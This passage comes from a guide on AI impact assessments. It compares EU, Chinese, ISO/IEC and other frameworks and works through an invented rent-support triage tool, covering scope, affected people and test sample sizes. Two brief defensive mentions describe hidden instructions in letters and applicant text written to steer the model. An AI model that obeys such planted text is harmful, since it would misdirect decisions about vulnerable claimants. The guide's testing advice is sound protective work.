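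One step, which has no counterpart in Article 27, assigns a maturity level to each organisation that builds or runs the application, based on its ability to manage AI security. That level should be at least as high as the application's risk grade, and an organisation that falls short should improve or be replaced. For the benefits office, this would mean assessing the software firm as well as the software, and also the office itself, since it runs the tool. A firm of five people might have written a good summariser but have nobody to answer the phone when it fails on payment day.

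The later stages cover testing and use. If an application contributes to major decisions, testers check whether people can understand the decisions and whether the results remain reliable when someone tampers with the input. The fraudster's letter containing hidden instructions would be a natural test case. For applications that could injure people, TC260 encourages organisations to arrange immediate relief after a serious accident without first settling who was at fault, because fault is hard to establish when nobody can fully explain what the AI did.

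Like the ethics-safety guideline, the draft has no role for the claimant. It lists only those who supply data or who build, deploy, run or use the system, so an assessor could complete all seven stages without mentioning the household.

China's third text concerns ethics review and imposes duties. Ten government departments issued the final trial version on 3 April 2026, according to Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026). Reviews focus on human well-being, fairness, and whether people can control and trust the system. They also cover how developers select training data and prevent bias and exploitation by algorithms.

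The draft of August 2025 describes the procedure in more detail, though the final version may differ on some points. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published the draft in English as *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026). It applies to universities, research institutes, medical institutions and companies whose AI research or development could raise ethical risks. The person in charge of a project must apply to the organisation's ethics committee, or to an outside service centre if the organisation has no suitable committee.

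The application has three parts. The first describes the project, including its algorithms, data sources, test methods, and expected fields of use and user groups. The second assesses the ethical risks of intended use, misuse and abuse, and sets out a plan to control them. The third is a written promise to follow the rules on ethics and research integrity.

At least five committee members consider the application under the general procedure. The committee must include experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. It normally has 30 days to approve the project, send it back for revision or refuse it. Two members are enough for projects whose risks are no greater than those of daily life. Activities on a special government list go to a second panel of experts. The software firm would have to apply for the letter tool because it develops the tool. The benefits office probably would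 not have to apply if it only bought the finished product.

That leaves a gap when the committee approves the tool and the office begins to use it. The committee will have seen a description of the expected users, but not how a caseworker with a heavy workload uses the tool.

### The international standard

ISO and IEC published their standard on impact assessment in May 2025. It is not binding by itself, but an organisation can adopt it by choice, because a customer insists, or because it already follows ISO/IEC 42001, the related standard for managing AI, under which organisations are expected to assess the impact of their systems.

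ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025) has two main parts. One is clause 5, which covers the assessment process: when to do an assessment, who is responsible, how to set thresholds for sensitive and restricted uses, how to analyse and report the results, who approves them, and how to monitor and review the assessment afterwards. An office could settle most of this once and apply it to every AI tool it buys.

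Clause 6 is about the document that comes out of the process. Its headings are:

- the scope of the assessment
- the system, including its purpose, intended uses and unintended uses
- the data and their quality
- the algorithms and models
- the place of deployment, including geography, languages and constraints
- the interested parties, both those whom the system affects directly and others
- actual and reasonably foreseeable impacts, including benefits, harms, failures and misuse
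- measures to address the harms and benefits

The standard has a separate heading for languages, which is useful to a benefits office that handles letters in Polish. Benefits and harms take up the most space, about three of the clause's twelve pages. The standard covers benefits, unlike Article 27, whose six elements are about harm. If the letter tool cuts the wait for a decision from eight weeks to three, an assessor has to weigh that gain for claimants against the harm to the five households that receive too little. The standard at least gives the assessor a place to record the gain.

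Five annexes follow. Annex C classifies harms and benefits, Annex D covers aligning the assessment with others an organisation has to do, and Annex E is a sample template of about seven pages. The template is informative, so an office may cut or rearrange it. Most offices will probably start with the template, since seven pages are less daunting than 64. Offices in the EU will still have to copy the relevant answers into the Commission's form.

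### Canada, the United States and South Korea

Canada introduced an early requirement with its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019. Federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use a system to make or support administrative decisions about people. The assessment is a questionnaire that assigns the system one of four impact levels, which determines duties such as outside review and human involvement. Departments must also publish the result. The directive is close to what Reisman and colleagues wanted from public agencies, except that it doesn't give outside researchers access.

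In the United States, federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It requires an impact assessment for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people. The assessment includes the purpose and expected benefit, the quality of the data, the possible impacts, the costs, the results of an independent review, plans for reassessment and a formal acceptance of the risk. Like the European office, an American benefits agency would have to determine whether a summary is a principal basis for the decision or whether the letter still is.

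Colorado has moved away from such duties. Its 2024 AI law required deployers to carry out impact assessments, but Aona, which sells AI risk software, reports that a later law, SB 189, replaces these with transparency duties from 1 January 2027. A company that screens job applicants in Denver would then have to disclose more, which helps applicants who know what to ask, but the law would no longer require it to assess the system for problems beforehand.

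South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, sets a softer duty. Companies that offer products or services with high-impact AI must make an effort to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights. Public bodies must give preference to products that come with an assessment, which may well be the stronger incentive for a firm that sells mostly to government.

### How the main texts cover the seven parts

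The table compares the five main texts with the seven parts of an application assessment. The TC260-005 column is based on the committee's official interpretation, the ethics measures column on the August 2025 draft, and the ISO/IEC 42005 column on the standard's headings. "Recommends" means the text has no legal force of its own on that point.

| Part | Article 27 | TC260-005 | January 2026 draft guide | Ethics measures | ISO/IEC 42005 |
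|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope and scenario | Requires | Names five settings of concern | Recommends, including whether to use AI at all | Requires | Recommends |
| 2. Affected people and tests | Requires the people and risks, omits tests | Recommends attention to vulnerable groups | Recommends tests, omits affected people as a role | Requires user groups, risks and test methods | Recommends |
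| 3. Risk grade | Omits | Omits | Recommends five grades | Requires a choice of procedure by risk | Recommends thresholds and scales |
| 4. Control measures and residual risk | Requires human oversight, omits residual risk | Recommends measures, omits residual risk | Recommends measures and checks, omits residual risk | Requires a control plan, omits residual risk | Recommends measures, no heading for residual risk |
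| 5. Emergency response | Requires measures if risks materialise | Recommends | Recommends, including shutdown | Requires an emergency plan | No heading of its own |
| 6. Traceable records | Omits | Recommends | Recommends | Requires | Recommends records of the assessment |
| 7. Monitoring, reassessment and retirement | Requires updates, omits retirement | Omits | Recommends all three | Requires follow-up reviews | Recommends monitoring and review |

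Article 27 requires neither a risk grade nor tests. The missing grade matters much less, because the Act has already classed the system as high-risk before the article applies. Element (f) requires the office to plan what to do when a risk materialises, but without tests the office might never find out that any payments need correcting.

Article 27 also doesn't require logging, but Article 26 requires deployers to keep the logs that a high-risk system generates automatically, if those logs are under their control. The logs may show that the tool produced a summary at 10:14. Whether they also show that the caseworker opened the letter depends on how the software firm built the tool, so the office would do well to ask about this before it signs the contract.

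None of the five columns includes residual risk. An assessor can list the harms and the measures against them without stating how much harm remains, which is the figure a manager needs to decide whether to go ahead. M-25-21 comes closest because it requires somebody to formally accept the risk, but a manager learns little from "we accept the risk" unless the document also gives a number, such as two households a week.

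None of the six elements in Article 27 requires the office to consult claimants either. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), which contains advice for EU-funded researchers, has sections on participation and on combining the FRIA with an ethics assessment. The advice is not official EU guidance and creates no obligations. If the office wants to know whether claimants would prefer a slower decision by someone who has read the whole letter, it will have to ask them on its own initiative.

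The same goes for the decision to use AI at all. A Chinese ethics committee can refuse a project, and the first step in the January draft is for organisations to judge whether the application is necessary. A European office does its Article 27 assessment after it has picked a system and possibly paid for it.

A European office could structure its assessment around the six elements, because it will have to submit them anyway. The ISO/IEC headings are useful for describing the data, the languages and the people affected, and the January draft is useful for planning the shutdown, the yearly tests and the retirement of the tool. The Chinese draft has no legal force in Europe, but a benefits office can still copy its better ideas.

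## Setting the scope and describing the scenario of use

Before anyone tests an application or grades its risk, the organisation has to decide whether the application needs a full assessment, what the assessment should cover and who will write it. The organisation then describes how the application is used, in enough detail for a stranger to picture an ordinary working day. An invented case illustrates these steps and all the later ones.

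A city office receives 25,000 applications a year for emergency rent support, which helps people who are behind on rent keep their homes. Of these, 2,500 are not in the official language. The office wants to buy a tool in which a commercial language model reads each application and recommends "fast track", "standard" or "query" to a caseworker, who decides. "Query" means that something seems to be missing, so the office writes to the applicant and pays nothing until they reply. A wrong "query" delays payment by three weeks, and some landlords will not wait that long.

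### A short screening

An organisation with fifty AI tools can't study them all in depth. The GovAI Coalition's *AI Governance Handbook* (2025), written for local agencies, reserves the full review for systems of medium and high risk. The organisation needs a screening to identify those systems, which can be a brief version of the assessment. ISO/IEC's *AI system impact assessment* (2025) adds that an organisation that assesses only "high-risk" systems should define the term in writing. Otherwise, most project managers will probably classify their own projects as low-risk.

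The Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025) describes how Australian federal agencies screen AI uses in two steps. They first check whether the use could do more than insignificant harm, would materially influence administrative decisions, could affect the public without human review, or involves personal data. A grammar checker usually needs no further assessment. For the remaining uses, an officer rates how likely and how serious each kind of harm would be with only the existing safeguards. The highest rating applies to the whole application. If every rating is low, the officer may recommend stopping there, but a second officer must agree. Otherwise the agency must do the full assessment, change the use until every risk is low, or drop the project.

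New South Wales leaves less to judgment. According to Apolitical's *New South Wales AI Assessment Framework*, agencies answer 16 questions that determine the risk level and a list of mandatory checks, such as a privacy or human rights assessment. The result of a fixed questionnaire is harder to dispute, but the questions cover only the risks their writers thought of. Two experienced officers might spot something unusual, but they might also be pressured to approve a popular project. A reasonable compromise is to use fixed questions and let staff raise the resulting risk level but not lower it.

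The rent-support tool should not get past the screening just because it only makes recommendations, as the firm that sells it will probably point out. Britain's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* is meant mainly for tools that deal directly with the public or have a "significant influence" on decisions that affect the public, and a recommendation can easily have that influence. The Dutch method for assessing algorithms, which Gerards, Muis and colleagues (2026) aligned with the EU's AI Act in *Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes*, also covers algorithms that influence how the government categorises people, for example by sorting applicants into three groups.

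The screening questions should be about effects on people more than technology, because most managers can answer "Could this delay a payment to someone?" without knowing how the software works. *FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024) reports on 15 pilots of the method's first version in Dutch government organisations. Some organisations were eager to take part but could not tell whether their technology involved an algorithm or affected fundamental rights. The researchers recommended a quick scan before the full process.

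The Queensland Government's *FAIRA LITE framework* is a short form for low-risk trials and proofs of concept, with a named officer accountable for the trial. It would suit a test on 200 old rent applications, since the office has already decided them and no payment depends on the result. A trial on new applications is different, because a wrong "query" delays the applicant by three weeks, even in a pilot.

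### Does the office need AI?

The Digital Transformation Agency asks agencies to describe the problem without mentioning AI or any other solution. Its example is an agency that receives too many public submissions to engage with their details in time. The rent office could write "People who are about to lose their homes wait as long as people who have months to spare" rather than "We have no AI tool for sorting applications", which names AI as the solution.

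The agency then lists ways to solve the problem without AI, since these may be cheaper, safer or more reliable. Gerards and colleagues follow the same order, putting the questions about "why" before any technical ones. *Manage*, part of a playbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also notes that AI may not be the right solution for a given task.

Suppose the office has ten caseworkers who each decide ten applications a day, which matches the 100 that arrive. But a backlog of 1,200 built up last winter, so a new application waits about 12 working days before anyone reads it. Sorting won't shorten that queue, because moving one applicant forward moves others back. Two temporary caseworkers could decide another 20 applications a day and clear the backlog in 60 working days. The office could also add a question to the form asking when applicants have to leave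 their homes, which would identify many of the urgent cases at almost no cost.

The case for the model now looks weaker, but part of it still holds. Some applicants will leave the new question blank and attach a court letter with the date on page three, which the model could catch. The model could also flag a missing bank statement on the day the application arrives, and a correct "query" at that point saves the applicant a long wait for bad news. The office should make both simple changes anyway and assess what the model adds to them.

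The assessment should also measure how well the present process works. The UK's *Algorithmic transparency data standard* has a field for the alternatives an agency considered or how it previously made the decision. For the rent office, the most useful figure would be how often caseworkers send unnecessary queries today. Without it, nobody will be able to tell in a year whether the tool has made things better or worse.

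The council may already have announced the tool, in which case the assessment risks merely defending that decision. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), which advises civil society groups, describes one sign of a weak assessment: it considers no alternatives and "reads like a justification for a decision already made". Even after an announcement, the assessors can narrow the use. They might conclude that the model should only recommend "fast track" and leave all queries to caseworkers, which would prevent the three-week error.

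### Where to draw the boundary

The rent office uses a chain of three programs. Scanning software turns posted letters into text, the language model reads the text, and a case-management program puts each case in a queue. The office can assess one component, the AI application or the whole chain.

Assessing one component is quick and makes most sense later, for instance when the scanning firm releases a new version. ISO/IEC caution that a change to one component can alter the effects of the whole system. Assessing the application is enough for many tools. Assessing the chain takes longer and involves several suppliers, but it can reveal errors that pass from one program to the next. If the scanner reads an eviction date of 3 May as 8 May, the model may reason correctly from the wrong date and recommend "standard", an error that tests of the model on clean text would never show.

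When a system uses several algorithms in sequence, Gerards and colleagues suggest that the team discuss the purpose, use and effects on rights of the whole chain, but examine the technology of each algorithm separately. The team starts with the last algorithm because it is closest to the policy's aim. The rent office would start with the recommendation and work back to the scanner. Its assessment could sensibly cover the process from the arrival of an application to the payment.

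Some risks will still fall outside the scope. Gerards and colleagues ask about side effects on other algorithms and processes. For example, the city might have a fraud-detection program that treats an earlier "query" as a warning sign, so a wrong "query" would count against the applicant for years. The office does not have to assess the fraud program, but it should record the connection and preferably remove it.

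### Who writes, who contributes and who approves

In Australian agencies, an assessing officer runs the process, an accountable owner is responsible for the use, and an approving officer has the authority to sign. The Digital Transformation Agency recommends spreading responsibilities over several people where feasible. A project manager who filled all three roles would propose, examine and approve the same tool. The agency also suggests recording who may stop the system.

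Gerards and colleagues want four to seven people to meet, including at least a project leader, a data scientist and a lawyer, with someone to chair the discussion. They suggest two two-hour sessions, then time for the lawyer to research the fundamental rights, then a final one-hour session. Excluding preparation, this takes six people a total of 30 person-hours, less than one employee's working week.

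The rent office should add to the team at least one caseworker who will use the tool, and preferably another who handles applications in other languages. ISO/IEC also mention labour representatives as possible contributors. The software firm should answer questions but not write the text. The team also needs permission to reach an unwelcome conclusion. ECNL quote Ioana Tuta of the Danish Institute for Human Rights, who looks for a team with human rights expertise and a mandate that includes advising against the system.

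The choice between an internal and an outside assessor is harder. Employees cost less, know how the work is done and will still be there when the tool changes, but they may have to criticise a project that their own manager wants. An outsider can do that more easily and may have seen the same mistake in other cities, but has only a few interviews in which to learn what caseworkers know from years of practice.

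After the Dutch pilots, some organisations planned to train their own staff, while others valued outside guidance. Straatman and colleagues recommend a process supervisor who guides the discussion but is independent of its substance. They also found that organisations struggled to get everyone they needed to attend, and often did not know when an answer was good enough. It helped to settle beforehand what the document was for and who owned it. Participants who had been sceptical were positively surprised, but their praise is probably less reliable than the complaints, because the organisations were volunteers and the university that evaluated half of the pilots had developed the method.

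So the rent office could write the assessment itself, with someone from another department as chair. For a large project, it might add an outside review, as Western Australia does. The state government sends a project's self-assessment to an independent advisory board if the remaining risk is mid-range or higher, or if the project costs more than $5 million. The board's advice is not binding, and the project can proceed during the review, so the agency may have finished building the system before the board objects.

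Someone senior then has to approve the result. In the Dutch method, the team advises on whether to use the algorithm and under what conditions, and the responsible manager or politician makes the decision and accepts any remaining risk. In the rent office, that could be the head of housing, who is accountable for late payments whether or not the algorithm caused them.

### Early enough to change the design

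EU law requires the assessment only before first use, when every option except going ahead may already be expensive. Gerards and colleagues warn against scheduling the sessions just before a delivery deadline. In *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights similarly say that the assessment must inform the decision to deploy, not merely justify it afterwards.

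The rent office should therefore draft its scenario before it invites bids, and complete the assessment before it commits to using the tool. Requiring that caseworkers always see the applicant's original documents beside the recommendation costs little at the drafting stage, but may cost a great deal once the firm has built the screens. The contract should also settle the points the Digital Transformation Agency lists for buyers, such as whether data will go abroad and what the buyer can do if the system malfunctions.

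The drawback of starting early is that the office does not yet know which model it will get or how well that model reads handwriting. It can mark those answers as unknown, with a date and the name of the person who will find out, which is more useful than a confident guess that nobody checks later. The Digital Transformation Agency expects agencies to revise their answers as the design becomes clearer.

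### What a vague description hides

The office might describe its tool as follows: "The office uses AI to help staff process applications for rent support more efficiently. Staff remain in control of all decisions." This description is nearly useless for the assessment because it hides most of the risks, even though both sentences could be true. It would be enough for a public list of AI projects, and the Digital Transformation Agency itself asks for an "elevator pitch" at the start of its form.

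The tool recommends which applicants the office should pay quickly and which it should question first. "Help staff" is too vague a description of this, since it could also mean checking the spelling of letters. Once the description includes the three recommendations, an assessor can ask what happens to someone who gets the wrong one, and will find the three-week delay.

The word "applications" leaves out that they are written in different languages. On an average working day, about ten are in a language other than the official one, and most caseworkers can't read them. Suppose the model that makes the recommendation also translates the application for the caseworker. If it misinterprets "the landlord has changed the locks", both the translation and the recommendation may be wrong, and the caseworker has nothing to check them against. An assessor would miss this risk without knowing who translates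 the applications.

Describing caseworkers as "in control" leaves out the time pressure they work under. If a caseworker has half an hour every morning to sort ten new applications, they have three minutes for each. With a forty-page file to read in that time, they will be tempted to accept whatever the tool recommends.

The vague version also omits what the tool can do. A caseworker can catch a mistake before it reaches the applicant if the tool can only write a note in the file, but not if it can send the query letter itself.

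### The description, filled in

A usable description states facts that someone could check. Gerards and colleagues ask what happens to the algorithm's output and which decisions are based on it. They also ask when, where and how often the organisation will use the algorithm, and for which people or files. NIST's *Map* adds the types of users, what they expect of the system, and the assumptions behind its purpose. The table lists these and the other facts an assessor needs, filled in for the invented rent office.

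| Item | Rent-support tool |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To get money sooner to people about to lose their homes, and to notice missing documents on the day an application arrives |
| Decision affected | How soon a caseworker decides the application, and whether the office asks for more information first |
| Exact role of the AI | Reads the form and documents, recommends "fast track", "standard" or "query" with a short reason, and translates where necessary |
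| Place in the work process | After scanning and before a caseworker has read anything. The caseworker accepts or changes the recommendation. "Fast track" leads to a decision within two working days, "standard" applications wait their turn, and "query" leads to a letter and a pause |
| Users | Ten caseworkers, who each have half an hour every morning for ten new applications |
| Volume and frequency | 25,000 applications a year, or about 100 per working day |
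| Languages and region | One city; 22,500 applications in the official language and 2,500 in others |
| Data sources | The form, tenancy agreement, bank statements, letters and court papers, and the office's own list of necessary documents |
| Tools and permissions | Can read the application and write a recommendation in the file; cannot send letters, change records or approve payments |
| Dependence on suppliers | One firm sells the tool, an AI company runs the model and another firm supplies the scanning software. The office cannot run the model itself |
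| Excluded uses | Refusing applications, setting the amount of support, detecting fraud and judging caseworkers' performance |
| Foreseeable misuse | Caseworkers accept recommendations without reading the file; managers treat a "query" as a sign of fraud; applicants add text meant to steer the model |

The row on the decision affected needs the most precise wording. The tool can affect the support by changing when it is paid, although the firm may argue that it has no influence because it doesn't recommend whether to pay or how much. Someone evicted in the second week of a three-week delay has lost the home the support was meant to help them keep, even if the office eventually pays in full.

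Listing a use as excluded does not prevent it unless something enforces the exclusion. The permissions already prevent the tool from refusing an application, but nothing in the table stops a manager from counting each caseworker's queries in a spreadsheet. If the exclusion is written down, caseworkers can at least cite it when they object.

People outside the office may adapt to the tool too. An advice charity might notice that applications with a court date in the first line usually get "fast track", and start putting the date there for all its clients. This could help those clients, but people without an adviser could end up waiting longer.

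The row on suppliers is often the least complete. Gerards and colleagues point out that an organisation using a pre-trained model from an outside company usually cannot find out what data the model was trained on or what biases it has. The office should say so in the description, because it will have to learn from its own tests how often the tool gets a "query" wrong.

General-purpose AI makes the description harder to write. Gerards and colleagues want the system to have a clear purpose, which a general model lacks until someone limits its use. If the office gave its caseworkers an ordinary chat assistant instead of this tool, they might use it both to translate letters and to judge whether applicants were lying. The office would have to describe and assess each of these uses separately, or block those it had not assessed.

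Before testing begins, the team should show the finished description to a caseworker who had no part in the project and ask what is wrong with it. The caseworker may point out that the weekend's online applications also arrive on Monday morning, so the half hour has to cover twenty applications instead of ten.

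## Identifying who is affected and testing the effects

The description of the rent-support tool lists ten users, all caseworkers. The people a wrong recommendation could harm most never see the tool, and some have never dealt with the office. The assessors now have to identify these people, work out how each could gain or lose, and test how often those gains and losses occur.

### Following an output to the people it reaches

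The easiest way to list the people affected is to take one output and ask who does what next. Suppose the tool wrongly recommends "query", and the caseworker, who is the only user in this example, writes to ask the applicant for a bank statement that is already in the file. The applicant takes a morning off work to get another copy. The landlord, who has already waited two months for the rent, goes to court in the second week. The family has to move, and the applicant's daughter changes schools.

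Assessors should examine the effects of correct outputs in the same way. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *NMIP algorithmic impact assessment* (2022), a guide for teams that want to build AI using British medical images, asks them to imagine the best and worst cases both when the system works as intended and when it fails. The worst case for a working system is easy to overlook. For example, a correct "query" can reach an applicant who is in hospital and can't answer it.

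| Who | How the tool could harm them | How it could help them |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants in the official language | A wrong "query" stops the payment for three weeks | A correct "query" on the first day saves a long wait for bad news |
| Applicants in another language | The model misreads a letter that the caseworker cannot read either | The model finds an eviction date that nobody in the office could have read |
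| Applicants whose urgency the model misses | "Standard" leaves them in the queue until after the eviction | None |
| Older and disabled applicants | The scanner misreads shaky handwriting, or they cannot fetch a document alone | They do not have to explain a forty-page file by telephone |
| Partners and children | They lose the home too | They keep the home and the school |
| Applicants who give up | They take the "query" letter for a refusal | A precise list of missing documents may keep them from giving up |
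| Landlords | They wait longer for the rent | The rent arrives sooner |
| Caseworkers | They take the blame for a recommendation they had three minutes to check | They spend less time sorting |

The applicants who give up are the hardest to find, because they don't complain and they look like closed cases in the office's statistics. An assessor could call thirty people who never answered a "query" last year and ask them why.

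Assessors also tend to treat older people, disabled people and children as one "vulnerable" group, although a tool can fail each of them differently. *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), draws on interviews with organisations that build or use high-risk AI. Interviewees working on public benefits said that a transcription tool may be less accurate when a disability distorts someone's voice. In schools, a reading test that tracks eye movements is a problem for children with dyslexia or poor sight. One organisation realised that its test might underrate children who speak another language at home, and asked the provider to change the texts.

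### Kinds of harm

Material harm should come first on the list, but it is easy to leave out. FRA spoke to eight providers and deployers in public benefits. Five raised bias without prompting and five raised privacy or data protection. None mentioned the right to social security and social assistance, although one provider mentioned loss of income. A benefits office exists to pay people money, so assessors should record how much money is at stake, how late it could arrive and what the household would live on until then.

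Unequal treatment often results from how people speak or write. An expert told FRA that officials will presume an asylum seeker is lying if the system that checks where applicants come from fails to recognise their dialect. Others worried that a police tool for spotting false theft reports would disadvantage people with a limited command of the language. The rent tool could have a similar effect if the model treats a clumsy sentence as a missing fact.

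A loss of privacy can also harm applicants financially. Bank statements show payments to a clinic or a church, and the model processes all of them even if the assessment requires only the balance. FRA also notes that people may express themselves less freely when an AI system assesses their application. An applicant who therefore doesn't mention a depressive illness may be leaving out the reason for their unpaid rent.

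Caseworkers who rely too heavily on an AI application's output harm applicants. Summarising the agency's findings in *Assessing Fundamental Rights Risks in High-Risk AI Systems*, Riehle (2026) notes that many organisations count on human oversight as their main protection, but that it may not work if staff over-rely on the output or fail to notice its errors. A caseworker who has accepted recommendations for two years may also no longer be able to sort applications without them. The Ada Lovelace Institute includes this loss of skill among the effects its teams must consider.

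Emotional dependence is a central risk for companion chatbots, but not a serious one for a tool that never talks to applicants. *我们还是理性人吗？* (Xin and colleagues, 2026), a Fudan University report on companion chatbots in the United States, describes suicides of under-age users and the lawsuits that followed. China has had special rules for human-like AI services in force since 15 July 2026, according to *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (Duan, Wang and colleagues, 2026). In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, Dong and Wang (2026) criticise the rules for using a single criterion to decide who is vulnerable, and want them to consider a user's mental condition too. If the rent office ever added a friendly chat assistant for anxious applicants, the office would have to assess how the assistant affects someone who talks to it every night instead of calling a debt adviser.

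Some effects are not visible to any individual user. A caseworker who sends one unnecessary letter to a Somali family sees one mistake. If the office sends forty such letters a year, word may spread that it doesn't pay Somali families, and some of them will stop applying. If ten cities buy the same tool, a family that moves to another of those cities meets the same error there. The office can see such effects only if someone adds up the cases. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) recommends that organisations also track staff workload and the resources the system consumes, which no applicant would notice either.

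### Past cases and missing data

Past failures are the easiest evidence to gather. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act*, by the Spanish federation of consumer groups CECU, describes SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud. SyRI used proxies for ethnicity and disproportionately targeted migrants and people on low incomes, and a court found it incompatible with the right to privacy. The rent office could check its own form for similar proxies. The form doesn't ask about ethnicity, but it asks for a name, a district and a language, which together come close to revealing it.

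A test for bias can only compare groups that the tester can identify. FRA describes a system that assesses the risks prisoners pose. Two audits found no bias in the variables the system used, yet an expert said that it seemed to systematically give Roma prisoners higher risk levels. Both the audits and the expert could be right if ethnicity was not one of those variables. A firm that sells recruitment software used nationality as a substitute for ethnicity, because applicants rarely state their ethnicity in a CV. Using nationality is better than having no data, but it misses every citizen who belongs to an ethnic minority.

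The rent office knows the language of each application but usually not whether the applicant has a disability. It could ask a disability organisation to write fifty realistic test applications, some handwritten and some with a helper's covering letter. Testing the system on these would reveal kinds of failure, but not how often they occur among real applicants.

The office should also choose its measure before it sees the results. A company that uses AI in recruitment told FRA that "with 10 different other metrics you can tell 10 different stories". For the rent office, the most useful measure is the share of each group's applications that wrongly receive a "query", because each wrong query makes an applicant wait three weeks for no reason.

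### What participation adds and costs

This kind of test still depends on what the office counts as a mistake. ECNL suggest that migrant organisations can point out problems such as informal housing and documents that don't match. Suppose an applicant rents a room from a cousin and has no written tenancy agreement. The office's list of necessary documents includes one, so the tool recommends "query" and a tester marks this as correct, even though the applicant can never send the document. More test files won't reveal this error, because it is in the list, but someone who has rented this way could quickly point it out.

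EU law encourages participation but does not strictly require it. Recital 96 of the AI Act recommends involving affected people, but recitals create no legal duties. Under the GDPR, an organisation that does a data protection impact assessment must seek the views of the people concerned or their representatives "where appropriate". *Participatory AI* (2025) calls this provision underused and notes that "where appropriate" leaves the organisation a lot of discretion.

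The Ada Lovelace Institute worked with the NHS AI Lab, part of Britain's public health service, to design a procedure for researchers and companies that wanted access to a planned national collection of medical images. The applicant team first spends three to five hours listing possible harms and benefits. The lab then pays 8 to 12 patients and members of the public to attend a three-hour workshop. The developers explain their project in plain English for 20 minutes and answer questions for another 20. For the next 45 to 60 minutes, the panel discusses who could benefit and who could be harmed, while the developers listen and speak only if the facilitator needs a fact. An independent expert, called the "critical friend", helps the panel with its questions.

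Afterwards the team revises its assessment. A rapporteur from the lab writes a separate account for the committee that decides on access, and the panel checks the rapporteur's notes. This is probably the best feature of the design, because the team can't leave out an awkward remark unnoticed.

Each panel member spends two hours on an induction, three in the workshop and up to four reviewing the team's changes. If the rent office did the same with ten people at €25 an hour, the fees would come to up to €2,250. Recruitment, interpreters and a facilitator might well cost more than that, but the total would still be modest compared with the price of the tool.

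The effects of participation are harder to establish. The lab's trial began in spring 2022 (Ipsos, 2022), and the collections involved included a database of Covid-19 chest images (NHS Transformation Directorate, *Governing the use of data for AI*). The University of Edinburgh's *Independent evaluation highlights impact and future potential of NHS AI Lab* summarises a study of the whole lab, which had £170 million to spend. It covers savings, benefits to patients and obstacles to adoption, but not whether the workshops changed any project. The design is therefore better evidence of what participation requires than of its effects.

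Ten people can't represent 25,000 applicants, and the institute aims for varied experience rather than a statistical sample. The people closest to eviction have the least time for workshops. CECU also warn of participation fatigue, which sets in when people keep giving their time and never find out what came of it. They distinguish five levels of participation, from informing people to giving them power over the decision, and want affected people to be able to stop a system. A city council is unlikely to give up that much power, but it should at least tell the panel at the start which decisions are still open. The rent office should hold its workshop before the main test, while the panel can still change what the testers count as an error.

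### Testing 1,000 old applications

The provider tested the tool with different documents and staff, so the office has to run it on its own files. The office takes a random sample of 1,000 applications from last year and has the tool make a recommendation for each.

The office also needs to know the right answer for each file. Two experienced caseworkers can read the file without seeing the model's recommendation and decide whether anything was missing. If they disagree, a third decides. For files in other languages, they need a human translation, not the model's own. This is safer than comparing the recommendations with what caseworkers did last year, because a model that repeated the caseworkers' mistakes would score perfectly on that comparison.

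The tool wrongly recommends "query" for only 26 of the 1,000 applications (2.6%), but the testers find that the error rate differs by language.

| Group | Tested | Wrong "query" | Rate | 95% interval | People a year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other languages | 100 | 8 | 8% | 4% to 15% | 200 | 100 to 375 |
| Official language | 900 | 18 | 2% | 1.3% to 3.1% | 450 | 285 to 705 |
| All | 1,000 | 26 | 2.6% | 1.8% to 3.8% | 650 | 445 to 945 |

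The yearly figures are each rate multiplied by the number of applications: 8% of 2,500 is 200 people, and 2% of 22,500 is 450. Applicants who write in another language send a tenth of the applications but make up almost a third of the people with a wrong "query". An office that knew only the average error rate would expect 65 such cases among them instead of 200.

The total is 650 only if caseworkers accept every recommendation. They will catch some of the errors, but probably fewer in languages they can't read. Some of the 650 people might have received an unnecessary query even without the tool.

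The 95% interval shows how much chance could have distorted the result. If the office drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true rate. The sample has only 100 files in other languages, so the interval is wide. The tool might delay 100 of these applicants a year, or it might delay 375, and an office would plan quite differently in each case.

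The groups differ by six percentage points, with an interval of roughly 2 to 13. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, although the exact size of the gap is less certain. The office already knows enough to tell the software firm that the tool has a language problem.

The testers should also count the opposite errors, where the tool recommends "standard" for an urgent application. A family with an eviction date next week may lose its home as a result. Urgent applications are rarer than ordinary ones, so the office may have to pick out last year's urgent cases and test them separately.

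### How large the test should be

A small test could have missed the problem. Among 200 random files, about 20 would be in another language. If the true error rate for these files is 8%, the office would have had about a 19% chance (0.92^20) of finding no errors in the group with the worst results.

A standard approximation gives the number of files a test needs:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ m²

Here p is the expected error rate and m is the margin of error the office will accept on either side. For other languages, with an error rate of 8% and a margin of two percentage points, n is about 700. The office could then estimate that between 150 and 250 people a year have a wrong "query". A margin of one point would require about 2,800 files, more than the office receives in these languages in a year. For the official language, an error rate of 2% and a margin of one point require about 750 files.

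A random sample would need 7,000 files to include 700 in other languages. Drawing the two groups separately takes only 1,450. At ten minutes a file, one reader needs about 240 hours, or six working weeks, and having a second person read every file doubles the total. The office must then weight each group's results by its share of applications. If it simply pooled the 1,450 files, the overall error rate would appear to be almost 5%, because files in other languages make up a much larger share of the sample than of the applications.

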